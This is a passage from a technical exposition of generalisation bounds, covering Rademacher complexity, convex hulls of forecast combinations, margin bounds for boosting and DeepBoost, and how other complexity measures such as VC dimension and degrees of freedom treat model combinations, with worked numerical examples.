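For one candidate $f_j$, the match $Z_j=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i f_j(x_i)$ is an average of independent terms with mean zero. Such an average satisfies $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_j}\le e^{\lambda^2b^2/2n}$ for every $\lambda>0$. The exponential of the largest match is no bigger than the sum of the exponentials of all $M$ matches, so

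$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E\max_j Z_j}\le\sum_{j=1}^M\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_j}\le M\,e^{\lambda^2b^2/2n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb E\max_j Z_j\le \ln M/\lambda+\lambda b^2/2n$, and $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\ln M}/b$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

| Candidates (b = 1) | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.118 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.215 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.679 | 0.303 | 0.096 |
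| 1,000 | 0.831 | 0.372 | 0.118 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the bound by about 40%. Halving the bound requires four times as much data. Under absolute error, the bound on the average gap is twice the figure in the table, so it is 0.43 with 10 candidates and 100 observations, which is large for outcomes between −1 and 1.

The formula depends on the number of candidates but not on how similar they are, although Rademacher complexity itself does depend on similarity. Ebtekar and colleagues explain a standard result that adding the same function to every member of a class leaves its complexity unchanged, because the added function's correlation with random signs is zero on average. Suppose ten forecasts always lie within 0.1 of one another. Subtracting the midpoint between the highest and the lowest on each date leaves ten functions between −0.05 and 0.05, and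 the bound for 100 observations falls from 0.215 to 0.011. Forecasters often build candidates with similar methods, so a bound based on the count alone can greatly overstate their complexity.

The same result means that low complexity is not evidence of accuracy. Adding 50 to every forecast would ruin all of them but leave the complexity of the class unchanged. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects only the size of a class and gives no reason to prefer one class over another of the same size. A small gap means that the training error is a reliable estimate of the error on new data, but both errors may still be large.

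### Where the bound is loose and where it fails

In the bread shop example, the later steps of the proof loosened the bound more than the first step did. In general, the later steps can loosen it only so far. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that reversing the symmetrisation argument gives a closely related lower bound, so the average largest gap is usually not far below the complexity. The first step replaces the chosen predictor's gap with the largest gap in the class. It has no comparable limit, because the predictor with the largest gap may be one that no sensible forecaster would choose.

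For classification into two categories, learning is possible from any source of data exactly when the largest gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Ebtekar and colleagues list other problems, including some high-dimensional regressions, where a method learns even though the largest gap doesn't shrink. They also consider it unsettled whether bounds of this type explain why neural networks avoid overfitting. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a method will overfit.

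The proof also requires the forecaster to fix the class before seeing the $n$ observations. Candidate models fitted on earlier data satisfy this. A forecaster who tries 1,000 specifications on the 100 observations, keeps the best ten and then chooses among them has to use the figure for 1,000 candidates (0.372), not the one for ten (0.215). Refitting the candidates on the same observations enlarges the class further, because the class then includes every model the refitting could have produced.

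Finally, the swapping step assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, so time series need a different argument. If demand grew between 2015 and 2025, swapping a day's demand from one year with a day's demand from the other makes a visible difference, and swapping single days breaks up a heatwave.

### When it is the right measure

Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, compare Rademacher complexity with restrictiveness, a measure that Fudenberg, Gao and Liang developed for economic models. Restrictiveness is how badly a model fits made-up data on average, relative to a baseline. The analyst chooses the made-up data and the measure of misfit. Ellis and Neff show that if the made-up outcomes are all patterns of plus and minus ones, equally weighted, and misfit is one minus the match, then the average misfit is one minus the empirical Rademacher complexity.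 For the models (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average misfit is 0.75.

They then set out eleven axioms that only Rademacher complexity satisfies, apart from a change of scale. One requires both made-up outcomes to be possible at every observation, and another requires that splicing any two permitted patterns of outcomes together gives a permitted pattern. The outcome at one observation can therefore never restrict the outcome at another. A forecaster of hourly electricity demand would reject this, since demand at three o'clock limits what it can plausibly be at four. The bound on the gap still holds, because its signs come from swapping observations and don't represent demand. But the objection suggests that the measure can exaggerate how easily a set of models would fit realistic data.

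One of their examples shows how much knowing more about the outcomes can tighten the bound. People choose between a sure payment and a gamble, and the true rule switches from the gamble to the sure payment at a certain stake. The model can only predict "always sure" or "always gamble", and each is wrong half the time. With 100 observations, the largest gap averages 3.98 percentage points. Their bound, based on restrictiveness, equals this figure exactly, while the symmetrisation bound is twice as large. But they calculate their bound from the true rule, which a forecaster does not know.

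Ellis and Neff also criticise the measure because it tends to zero as $n$ grows for a wide range of models with two possible outcomes, including every model in their comparison of theories of choice under uncertainty. The limit therefore doesn't distinguish a model from one that allows strictly more behaviour. The complexity of a finite list of bounded forecasts also tends to zero, by the formula above. Comparisons of complexity are therefore informative only at a stated sample size, which suits a forecaster with a short record.

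*Do We Really Need the Rademacher Complexities?* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2026) challenges the need for Rademacher complexity more directly. For squared loss and a convex class, the sharpest general bounds used a local form of the complexity, which looks only at predictors close to one another. As the sample grows, the sums of random signs behave increasingly like normal random variables, and the complexity approaches a limit that is often much smaller and easier to calculate. Bartl and Mendelson prove that this limit is essentially enough to bound the error in finite samples, even when the data have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are not especially rare. Their result requires that the tails are not too extreme and that the learner knows roughly in advance how far apart the predictors are.

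Their example is a regression on $d$ variables in which the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most one. This is close to forecast combination, because the allowed coefficients include the weights of every convex combination of $d$ forecasts. For a fixed accuracy, the new bound requires a sample size that grows like $\log d$, while for some heavy-tailed data the bounds based on Rademacher complexity require a sample size at least on the order of $d^{1/4}$.

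Bartl and Mendelson say that their procedure is not computationally feasible, so the result shows only what is possible in principle. They also note that empirical risk minimisation is far from optimal when the tails are heavy. Therefore, neither the better bound nor the bounded-loss theorem applies when a forecaster fits weights by least squares to data with occasional extreme values.

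## Why a convex hull has the same Rademacher complexity as its members

The convex hull of ten candidate models has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as the ten candidates, even though it contains infinitely many models. Bartlett and Mendelson prove this in the second part of their Theorem 12. The formula for a list of $M$ candidates grows with $\ln M$, so it gives no bound for an infinite set such as the hull.

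### The theorem and its proof

For any class $\mathcal F$ and any sample $S$,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\operatorname{conv}\mathcal F)=\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F).$$

To prove it, fix one pattern of signs and write $Z_j=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i f_j(x_i)$ for the match of candidate $j$. The match of a combination is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i f_w(x_i)=\sum_j w_j Z_j ,$$

which averages the candidates' matches with the same weights. An average with convex weights cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no combination matches the signs better than the best single candidate does. That candidate also belongs to the hull, with a weight of one. The best match is therefore the same in both classes for every pattern of signs, and so is its average over all patterns.

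For the models (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull contains the predictions $(t,1-t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1.

| Signs | Match of (t, 1 − t) | Best t | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5 | any | 0.5 |
| +, − | t − 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −, + | 0.5 − t | 0 | 0.5 |
| −, − | −0.5 | any | −0.5 |

The last column averages 0.25, the same as for the two models alone. On the graph of predictions, each sign pattern is a direction, and the best match measures how far the class extends in that direction. Taking the hull fills in the space between the candidates but does not extend the class in any direction.

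The proof makes no assumptions about how the data were generated, so the theorem also holds for a sample with trends or autocorrelation. Independence matters only for relating complexity to the generalisation gap.

### Why the weights must be limited in size

Weights that sum to one but may be negative give the predictions $(t,1-t)$ for every real $t$. With $t=100$, the prediction is (100, −99), and its match with the signs (+, −) is 99.5. This match grows without limit as $t$ increases, and the match with (−, +) grows without limit as $t$ decreases. The affine hull of these two models therefore has infinite complexity.

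What matters is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the weights sum to one and their absolute values sum to at most $A$. The positive weights then total at most $(A+1)/2$, and the negative ones at most $(A-1)/2$ in size. To match the signs best, the forecaster puts all the positive weight on the candidate with the highest match and all the negative weight on the one with the lowest. Reversing every sign turns the lowest match into minus the highest, so on average the two contribute

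$$\frac{A+1}{2}\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\frac{A-1}{2}\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=A\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F).$$

Convex weights are the case $A=1$. The weights 5/3 and −2/3, which corrected two forecasts that were both too high, have $A=7/3$. Allowing all weights of that size multiplies the complexity by 7/3. Because complexity usually falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, bringing it back down takes about 5.4 times as much data.

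| Weights allowed on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One model only | 0.25 |
| Convex | 0.25 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | 0.50 |
| Each between 0 and 1, any sum | 0.50 |
| Sum to one, absolute values sum to at most 7/3 | 0.58 |
| Sum to one, no other limit | infinite |
| Unrestricted | infinite |

Bartlett and Mendelson's version of the theorem also covers the third row. Their definition of Rademacher complexity takes an absolute value, so each candidate already counts together with its negative, and allowing the negative weights in that row does not increase the complexity.

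*Greedy Convex Ensemble* (2019) similarly reports that unrestricted linear combinations of even very simple base models can have unbounded capacity, while their convex combinations are still rich but have bounded capacity.

A method with infinite Rademacher complexity does not necessarily overfit. In the easy simulations by Zou and colleagues, unrestricted weights did almost as well on new data as on the training data. Least squares was unlikely to overfit much with so many observations for eleven candidates, but a guarantee for it has to use a measure other than Rademacher complexity.

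### One bound for every convex weighting

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and $c$, and changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$. The theorem, together with contraction and McDiarmid's inequality, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(f_w)\le\hat R(f_w)+2L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for all convex } w.$$

The complexity on the right is that of the $M$ candidates. The inequality holds for all convex weights at once, including those the forecaster chooses after seeing the data, whether by least squares, by judgement or by trying a thousand schemes and keeping the best. The candidates still have to be fixed before the forecaster sees the data.

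Counting the possible weightings would give a much looser bound. If a forecaster sets the weights on ten candidates in steps of 0.01, there are about 4.3 trillion possible weightings. Treating each as a separate model gives a complexity bound of 0.76 under the formula for a finite list of models, with 100 observations and predictions between −1 and 1. The theorem lowers this to 0.21, the bound for the ten candidates alone, because the weightings add no new corners to the convex hull.

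If outcomes also lie between −1 and 1, the full bound on the generalisation gap under absolute error is then about 0.67 at 95 per cent confidence. Absolute error can be at most 2 here, so the guarantee is weak for a forecaster with 100 observations, but it is no weaker than the guarantee for selecting a single candidate.

### The loss of an average

The theorem applies to the complexity of predictions, but the generalisation gap is measured in losses, and combining models can increase the complexity of their losses. Suppose both outcomes in the two-date example are 0.5. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then wrong by 0.5 on each date, in opposite directions, and have the same squared losses. Choosing between them cannot change the loss, so the complexity of their losses is zero. But a combination can have any squared loss from 0 to 0.25, so the complexity of the losses over the hull is 0.0625.

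The increase can be small. In the bread shop, twice the complexity of the losses is 3.25 for the two models and 3.29 for their hull. Contraction gives a bound of 6 for both.

For squared error, there is a sharper way to compare the guarantees. The squared loss of a combination with convex weights is

$$\Big(\sum_j w_jf_j-y\Big)^2=\sum_{j,k}w_jw_k\,(f_j-y)(f_k-y).$$

The products $w_jw_k$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the loss is a convex combination of products of errors, and the theorem applies to those products. Ten candidates give 55 distinct products of errors, including the ten squared errors.

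If predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, subtracting a suitable midpoint for each observation puts every product between −2 and 2 without changing the complexity. With 100 observations, the formula for a list bounds the complexity of the losses by 0.57 for the hull and 0.43 for the ten candidates. Contraction alone gives a bound of 0.86 for the hull.

For squared error, the loss that forecasters use most, the best of these guarantees is about a third weaker for combining ten candidates than for selecting among them. The difference never exceeds 41 per cent, however many candidates there are, because the number of products is at most $M^2$. For absolute error, the two guarantees are equal.

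### Boosting and margins

This line of argument began with a puzzle about classification. Boosting builds a weighted vote from many simple classifiers, each of which outputs plus or minus one. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, adds one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the training examples that the current vote misclassifies.

Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee (1998) found in experiments that AdaBoost's combined vote often kept getting more accurate on new data as classifiers were added, even after the vote had classified every training example correctly. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) recall in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* that this was surprising, because each added classifier makes the model more complicated.

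Schapire and his co-authors explained the improvement in terms of margins. The margin on an example is the total weight of the classifiers that get it right minus the total weight of those that get it wrong, with the weights scaled to sum to one. If classifiers with weights 0.5 and 0.3 are right and one with weight 0.2 is wrong, the margin is 0.6. Later rounds of boosting can raise the margins even when the training error is already zero.

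The hull theorem leads to a bound of this kind in one step. Replace the error count with a cost that is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a margin of $\gamma$. Its slope is $1/\gamma$, so contraction multiplies the complexity by $1/\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every vote $f$ in the hull satisfies

$$P(\text{error})\le \text{share of training margins below }\gamma+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

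The number of classifiers in the vote does not appear in the bound. If AdaBoost chooses from 1,000 possible classifiers and trains on 10,000 examples, the middle term is at most 0.37 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.15 for a margin of 0.5, whether the vote uses ten of the classifiers or all 1,000.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2005) describe in *Complexities of Convex Combinations and Bounding the Generalization Error in Classification* how their earlier work removed a logarithmic factor from the 1998 bound. They consider that improvement insignificant in itself, but their method also covered classes other than convex hulls.

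A classifier can use convex weights without losing accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the winner of the vote unchanged. Any vote with non-negative weights can therefore be rescaled to belong to the hull. In forecasting, however, halving the weights halves the forecast. If the best weights add up to 1.5, requiring them to add up to 1 rules out the most accurate combination.

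*Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) uses the theorem to prove an upper bound on AdaBoost's error that matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. *Beyond Error Mitigation* (2026) applies the theorem to boosting on noisy quantum computers, after scaling the weights to sum to one.

Another use is in agnostic boosting, which does not assume that any rule in a known class gives the correct labels. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) splits the sample into three parts and runs a version of AdaBoost on the first part once for every possible labelling of it. With 300 observations, 100 of them in the first part, this produces $2^{100}$ votes. Choosing the best of these directly on a validation set would fail, because a bound based on the number of votes stays large however much data there is.

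Instead, they use a margin bound that holds for the whole hull, which they derive by bounding the hull's Rademacher complexity. At each of a short list of margin levels, they keep the vote with the fewest examples below that level in the second part of the sample. They then use the third part to choose among these few votes.

The procedure takes exponential time, so it shows how much data is enough but is not practical. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs nearly as little data and runs in polynomial time when the other parameters of the problem are fixed.

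### Equal bounds and unequal gaps

In the bread shop example, the largest gap in the hull averages 1.50 over all possible five-day weeks, the same as for the two models alone. But the gap that matters to the forecaster is that of the predictor actually chosen, which averages 0 for a model fixed in advance, 0.80 for fitted convex weights and 1.00 for selection. Combining therefore has a smaller average gap than selecting here, and comparing the bounds would not have shown this.

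The order can also reverse. Suppose forecast A is always wrong by 1 and forecast B by 3, and independent coin tosses decide whether each is too high or too low. With five past observations, the average results under squared error are as follows.

| Method | Training error | Risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the better forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fit convex weights | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

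Selection always picks A, so chance doesn't affect the choice and there is no generalisation gap. Fitted weights respond to chance patterns in the five errors, so their training error underestimates their error on new data. They still forecast better than selection, because a little weight on B cancels some of A's errors. A smaller gap is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer a method.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko similarly criticise bounds for the whole hull because they ignore that a learning algorithm may use only a small part of it. In experiments with AdaBoost, they found that error bounds held with smaller complexity exponents than theory could justify for the whole hull. They propose measures that depend on the chosen combination, such as how concentrated its weights are and how much its classifiers cluster into similar groups.

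*Bounding the generalization error of convex combinations of classifiers* (Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Lozano, 2003) defines one such measure, the approximate dimension. It is the number of weights left after dropping as many of the smallest as possible without their sum exceeding a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.1, a combination with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and eight weights of 0.0125 has approximate dimension 2, while a combination with ten equal weights has approximate dimension 9.

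This ranking can mislead forecasters because approximate dimension describes only the final combination, not how much searching produced it. Equal weights fixed in advance, for example, have no systematic generalisation gap, whatever their approximate dimension, because they do not respond to the data.

### Candidates fitted on the same data

So far the candidates were fixed before the forecaster saw the $n$ observations. Forecasters with short records often use the same data to fit the models and to weight them, which enlarges the class to everything the fitting could have produced. If the model families are $\mathcal H_1,\dots,\mathcal H_p$, the combination lies in the hull of their union, and the theorem gives

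$$\mathfrak R_n\big(\operatorname{conv}(\mathcal H_1\cup\dots\cup\mathcal H_p)\big)=\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_1\cup\dots\cup\mathcal H_p)\ge\max_k\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_k).$$

Combining the fitted models is no more complex than selecting one of them after seeing the data. But it is at least as complex as the richest model family, so it can be much more complex than a simple family chosen in advance.

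Suppose a chain has four days of sales from each of its 25 shops, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A pooled model predicts the same level for every shop, and a separate model predicts a level for each shop. With these 100 observations, the Rademacher complexity is 0.08 for the pooled family and 0.375 for the separate one. The separate family contains the pooled one, so their union and its convex hull also have complexity 0.375. A forecaster who would otherwise have used only the pooled model makes the class nearly five times as complex by combining the two.

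That seems too high if the separate model gets only a small weight. Suppose the forecaster fixes weights of 0.8 on the pooled model and 0.2 on the separate one before seeing the data. The best matches of the two families then add in proportion to the weights, so the complexity is $0.8\times0.08+0.2\times0.375=0.14$. The hull theorem cannot give this figure because it covers all convex weights, including a weight of one on the separate model.

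Cortes, Mohri and Syed (2014), in *Deep Boosting*, extend the weighted average to weights chosen after seeing the data. Their theorem is about classification by a weighted vote. For a margin $\rho$ fixed in advance, and for every vote with convex weights $\alpha_t$ on classifiers from families $\mathcal H_{k_t}$,

$$P(\text{error})\le\text{share of training margins at most }\rho+\frac4\rho\sum_t\alpha_t\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_{k_t})+C .$$

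The middle term is an average of the families' complexities, weighted by their shares of the vote. A vote can therefore include a few very deep decision trees, which form a complex family, and still have a good guarantee if their total weight is small. The ordinary bound uses the complexity of the whole union, which is never smaller than this weighted average.

The proof adapts a technique from the 1998 margin paper. It approximates the vote by drawing a limited number of classifiers at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and taking their unweighted average. Once the number of draws from each family is fixed, the complexity of such averages is itself a weighted average, as in the shop example. The proof must also account for all the ways of dividing the draws between the families. The extra term $C$ covers this and the usual uncertainty about the sample.

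The term $C$ in the bound is large when data are scarce. With two families, a margin of 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, $C$ is about 0.98 for 100 observations and 0.13 for 10,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so at 100 observations the bound gives almost no information. The bound supports the idea that a complex model with a small weight does limited harm, but it gives no usable guarantee to a forecaster with few observations.

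Cortes and colleagues used the bound to design an algorithm, DeepBoost, which adds a penalty on each classifier's weight to the training loss. The penalty is larger for classifiers from more complex families. DeepBoost reduces to AdaBoost when it uses AdaBoost's usual loss and no penalty. *Multi-Class Deep Boosting* (Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed, 2014) extends the method to problems with more than two classes.

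On a breast cancer dataset, DeepBoost had an average error of 3.73 per cent, compared with 4.29 per cent for AdaBoost using trees of depth one and 4.37 per cent using trees of depth two. A version of AdaBoost that penalises all weights equally had an error of 4.08 per cent. The standard deviations were all above 2 percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence that the complexity penalty improves accuracy. The ensembles differed more clearly in size, with DeepBoost using about 22 trees on average, the equal-penalty version about 44 and ordinary AdaBoost 100.

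## Measures of complexity on which a combination can differ from its members

A set of models and its convex hull have the same Rademacher complexity, but other common measures of complexity give them different values. The hull of a very simple class can be infinitely complex by one such measure, while under another the complexity of a combination with fixed weights equals the average complexity of its members. Whether combining models adds complexity therefore depends on the measure, and the measures differ in how well they track the generalisation gap.

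### Dimensions and covering numbers

Four of these measures describe how varied the functions in a class are.

- The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to functions whose only values are 0 and 1. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.
- The pseudo-dimension extends this to functions with other values. It is the largest number of points at which someone can set levels so that the class produces every pattern of values above and below them.
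- The fat-shattering dimension also requires each value to clear its level by at least a chosen amount $\gamma$.
- The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to have one within a distance $u$ of every member of the class. Its logarithm is the entropy of the class. Distance here means the root-mean-square difference between predictions.

A list of ten candidate models has a pseudo-dimension of at most 3, because producing every pattern on four points takes at least 16 functions. Their convex hull can have a pseudo-dimension of 9, the number of weights that can vary freely. By this measure, combining ten models can be much more complex than selecting one of them.

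### Step functions and staircases

The difference can be infinite. The class of step functions that are 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards has VC dimension 1. A step function can give a single point either label, depending on which side of the point the threshold lies, but no step function gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger.

A convex combination of step functions is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, rising by $w_j$ at the $j$-th threshold. For any $m$ points in increasing order, let the levels be $1/(m+1),\,2/(m+1),\dots,m/(m+1)$. A staircase can pass slightly above or below the level at each point, in any pattern, and still never fall if these shifts are smaller than half the distance between levels. This works for every $m$, so the pseudo-dimension of the hull is infinite.

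Finding the Rademacher complexity starts with putting the sample points in increasing order and attaching a random sign to each. A step function's match with the signs is the sum of the signs from its threshold onwards, divided by $n$. With five points and the signs −, +, +, −, +, the sums are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1, counting from the right. The best threshold is at the second-smallest point and gives a match of 2/5.

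The running total of $n$ coin tosses is a random walk, and its highest value averages about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the step functions a complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt n$. Staircases have the same complexity because they form the convex hull of the step functions.

| Measure | Step functions | Staircases |
|---|---|---|
| VC or pseudo-dimension | 1 | infinite |
| Fat-shattering dimension, γ = 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
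| Entropy at distance u | grows like log(1/u) | grows like 1/u |
| Rademacher complexity, n = 100 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The conflict disappears when the measure of complexity requires a function to lie above or below each level by at least a margin $\gamma$. For a staircase to be able to be high at one point and low at the next, the levels at those points must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. All the levels must fit between 0 and 1, so staircases can produce every pattern on at most $1/(2\gamma)$ points. For 100 points, the margin can be no more than 0.005.

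An infinite pseudo-dimension is no evidence that staircases overfit badly, because a deviation of 0.005 affects the pseudo-dimension as much as one of 0.5. Rademacher complexity weights deviations by their size, as does the generalisation gap when the loss has a limited slope. Under absolute error, for example, changing every prediction by 0.005 changes the loss by at most 0.005.

### What the equality implies for the other measures

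Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, used the fact that a class and its convex hull have equal Rademacher complexity to bound the hull's fat-shattering dimension. Suppose each of the $n$ sample points has a fixed level and, for every assignment of signs to the points, some function in the class lies at least $\gamma$ above the level at each plus and at least $\gamma$ below it at each minus. The correlation between the levels and random signs averages zero, so the class's Rademacher complexity is at least $\gamma$.

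If the original class has complexity at most $c/\sqrt n$ on $n$ points, so does its hull. The hull can then produce every pattern with clearance $\gamma$ only if $\gamma\le c/\sqrt n$, so only if $n\le c^2/\gamma^2$. For staircases and a clearance of 0.05, this bound is about 255 points. The true maximum is 10, so the bound is loose, but it is finite, whereas the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

Suppose the fat-shattering dimension of a class grows like $\gamma^{-p}$ as the clearance shrinks. Mendelson shows that the dimension of the hull grows no faster than $\gamma^{-2}$ if $p$ is below 2, and no faster than $\gamma^{-p}$ if $p$ is above 2. If $p$ equals 2, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Mendelson concludes that a learner can often work in the hull instead of the original class without a significant disadvantage.

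If the covering number of a class grows like $u^{-V}$, the entropy of its hull grows at most like $u^{-2V/(V+2)}$, as Koltchinskii and Panchenko recall. For step functions $V=2$, because two of them are within $u$ of each other when at most a share $u^2$ of the data lies between their thresholds, so the exponent for staircases is 1. With evenly spread data, reducing $u$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of step functions needed to cover the class from 50 to 5,000. This only about doubles the entropy of the class, while the entropy of staircases rises roughly tenfold.

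Combination adds less complexity to richer classes. Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds*, consider classes whose entropy, and not just their covering number, grows like $u^{-V}$. The entropy of the hull grows roughly like $u^{-2}$ if $V$ is below 2, and at the same rate as the class's own entropy if $V$ is above 2. They credit the first bound on the entropy of a hull to Dudley, and note that the bounds for these richer classes are known to be sharp.

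The extra detail in a hull can matter when the data contain little noise. If outcomes follow a single step function exactly, a forecaster who knows this only has to locate the threshold between two neighbouring observations, so the average error falls like $1/n$. If the outcomes follow an unknown staircase, the bound from Bousquet and colleagues falls like $n^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01 for 1,000 observations. Rademacher complexity is the same for both problems, but local Rademacher complexity can differ between them.

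### Effective degrees of freedom

All the measures so far describe a class of predictors. Effective degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure, including any part of it that uses the data to choose weights. Suppose the inputs are fixed and each outcome is an unknown mean plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the procedure produces fitted values $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$, its degrees of freedom are

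$$\mathrm{df}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

A procedure that closely follows the noise in each outcome has many degrees of freedom. If new outcomes are drawn at the same inputs, their expected squared error exceeds the expected training error by exactly $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}/n$. When the two squares are expanded, only the covariance between fitted values and outcomes differs. Degrees of freedom therefore give the average generalisation gap, whereas Rademacher complexity only bounds it. The identity covers squared error at the original inputs, so it is less informative about forecasts at new ones.

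A linear regression with $k$ parameters has $k$ degrees of freedom. Covariances add up, so a combination with fixed weights has the weighted average of its members' degrees of freedom. Three regressions with 2, 5 and 11 parameters and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give

$$0.5\times2+0.3\times5+0.2\times11=4.7.$$

With 50 observations and a noise variance of 1, the average gap is 0.19 for the combination and 0.08, 0.20 and 0.44 for its members. The combination is simpler than the largest model but more complex than the smallest. The same rule holds for trees or any other fitting method, provided the forecaster fixes the weights in advance.

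When the weights depend on the data, a second term appears. If the noise is normal and the fit changes smoothly enough with the data, the degrees of freedom equal the expected sum of the sensitivities $\partial\hat y_i/\partial y_i$, a result that Chen, Lin and Sen (2015), in *On Degrees of Freedom of Projection Estimators*, derive from Stein's lemma. For a combination of regressions with $k_j$ parameters, the product rule gives

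$$\mathrm{df}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_j w_jk_j\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\sum_j f_j(x_i)\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial y_i}\Big].$$

The second term measures how strongly the choice of weights responds to the outcomes. For example, if the Mallows criterion, a penalised training error, leads to equal weights on two nested regressions, choosing those weights adds one degree of freedom. (Regressions are nested when each larger one contains all the variables of the smaller ones.)

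Without a penalty, the first term can rise instead. Suppose the three regressions above are nested and the forecaster fits convex weights by least squares on the same data. The largest regression has the lowest training error of any combination, so it gets all the weight and the degrees of freedom rise from 4.7 to 11.

### Fitting weights compared with selecting

If the candidate forecasts are fixed, only the weights use degrees of freedom. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) shows that when a fit is the nearest point of a flat-sided set such as the convex hull, the degrees of freedom depend on the dimension of the face where that point lies, which is one for an edge and zero for a corner. For convex weights on forecasts that are not redundant, the degrees of freedom are therefore the expected number of positive weights minus one.

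The selection of a single forecast also depends on the data, and can be more sensitive to them. An example is the earlier pair of models, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each outcome.

| True means on the two dates | Select a model | Fit convex weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

By this measure, combining can be simpler or more complex than selecting from the same two forecasts. In the first row, the models are equally good, and combining is simpler because a small change in the outcomes can make the selected forecast jump from one model to the other, while fitted weights move gradually. In the second row, combining is slightly more complex because the first model is exactly right and selection usually picks it.

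Degrees of freedom can exceed the number of outcomes when selection jumps between models. If the noise in the first row falls to a standard deviation of 0.1, selection has 5.6 degrees of freedom with only two outcomes to fit. The average gap still shrinks, because it also depends on the noise variance. Chen and colleagues discuss similar examples by Kaufman and Rosset and by Janson and co-authors, who argue that degrees of freedom may not be a suitable measure of complexity in such problems. Most of those examples involve non-convex sets, such as a list of separate models, and convex weights avoid this particular difficulty.

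Degrees of freedom can be far below the pseudo-dimension. The class of all increasing functions has infinite pseudo-dimension. A least-squares fit over this class is a staircase, and its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of distinct levels. For 100 observations of pure noise, that number is about 5.2, so least squares over this class overfits these data about as much as a regression with five parameters.

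### Elder's experiment with bagged trees

In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed estimating the sensitivities of a complicated procedure by simulation, under the name generalised degrees of freedom. The method adds a little noise to the outcomes, reruns the whole modelling procedure and records how far each fitted value moves with its own outcome. Repeating this many times gives a slope for each observation, and the sum of the slopes estimates the degrees of freedom.

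Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, used the method to investigate why averages of many trees predict well despite looking so complex. The data were 100 points from a two-input surface that a tree with four splits could reproduce exactly, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Elder compared single trees with bags of five trees. Bagging fits each tree to a bootstrap sample ($n$ random draws from the data with replacement) and averages the trees' predictions. Each estimate used 50 rounds of added noise.

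| Inputs offered to the trees | Single tree | Bag of five trees |
|---|---|---|
| The two real inputs | 3.67 | 3.05 |
| Two real and eight random inputs | 4.96 | 4.15 |

The figures are generalised degrees of freedom per split allowed in each tree. A linear regression used about one degree of freedom per parameter, as expected in theory. A bag contains five times as many splits as a single tree of the same permitted size, yet it responded about 17 per cent less to the added noise. Adding useless inputs raised the complexity of both procedures because the search had more chances to find a variable that matched the noise.

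The slopes of an equal-weighted average are the average of its members' slopes, so the bag cannot be simpler than each of the five trees in it, although Elder describes it that way. The reduction probably comes from the resampling. A bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the observations on average, and a tree's fit does not respond to outcomes outside its sample. A fully grown tree fitted to all $n$ observations reproduces every outcome and has $n$ degrees of freedom, while one fitted to a bootstrap sample has about $0.63n$. The experiment used one surface and bags of five trees, so the 17 per cent is only a rough guide to other problems.

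### Forests as smoothers

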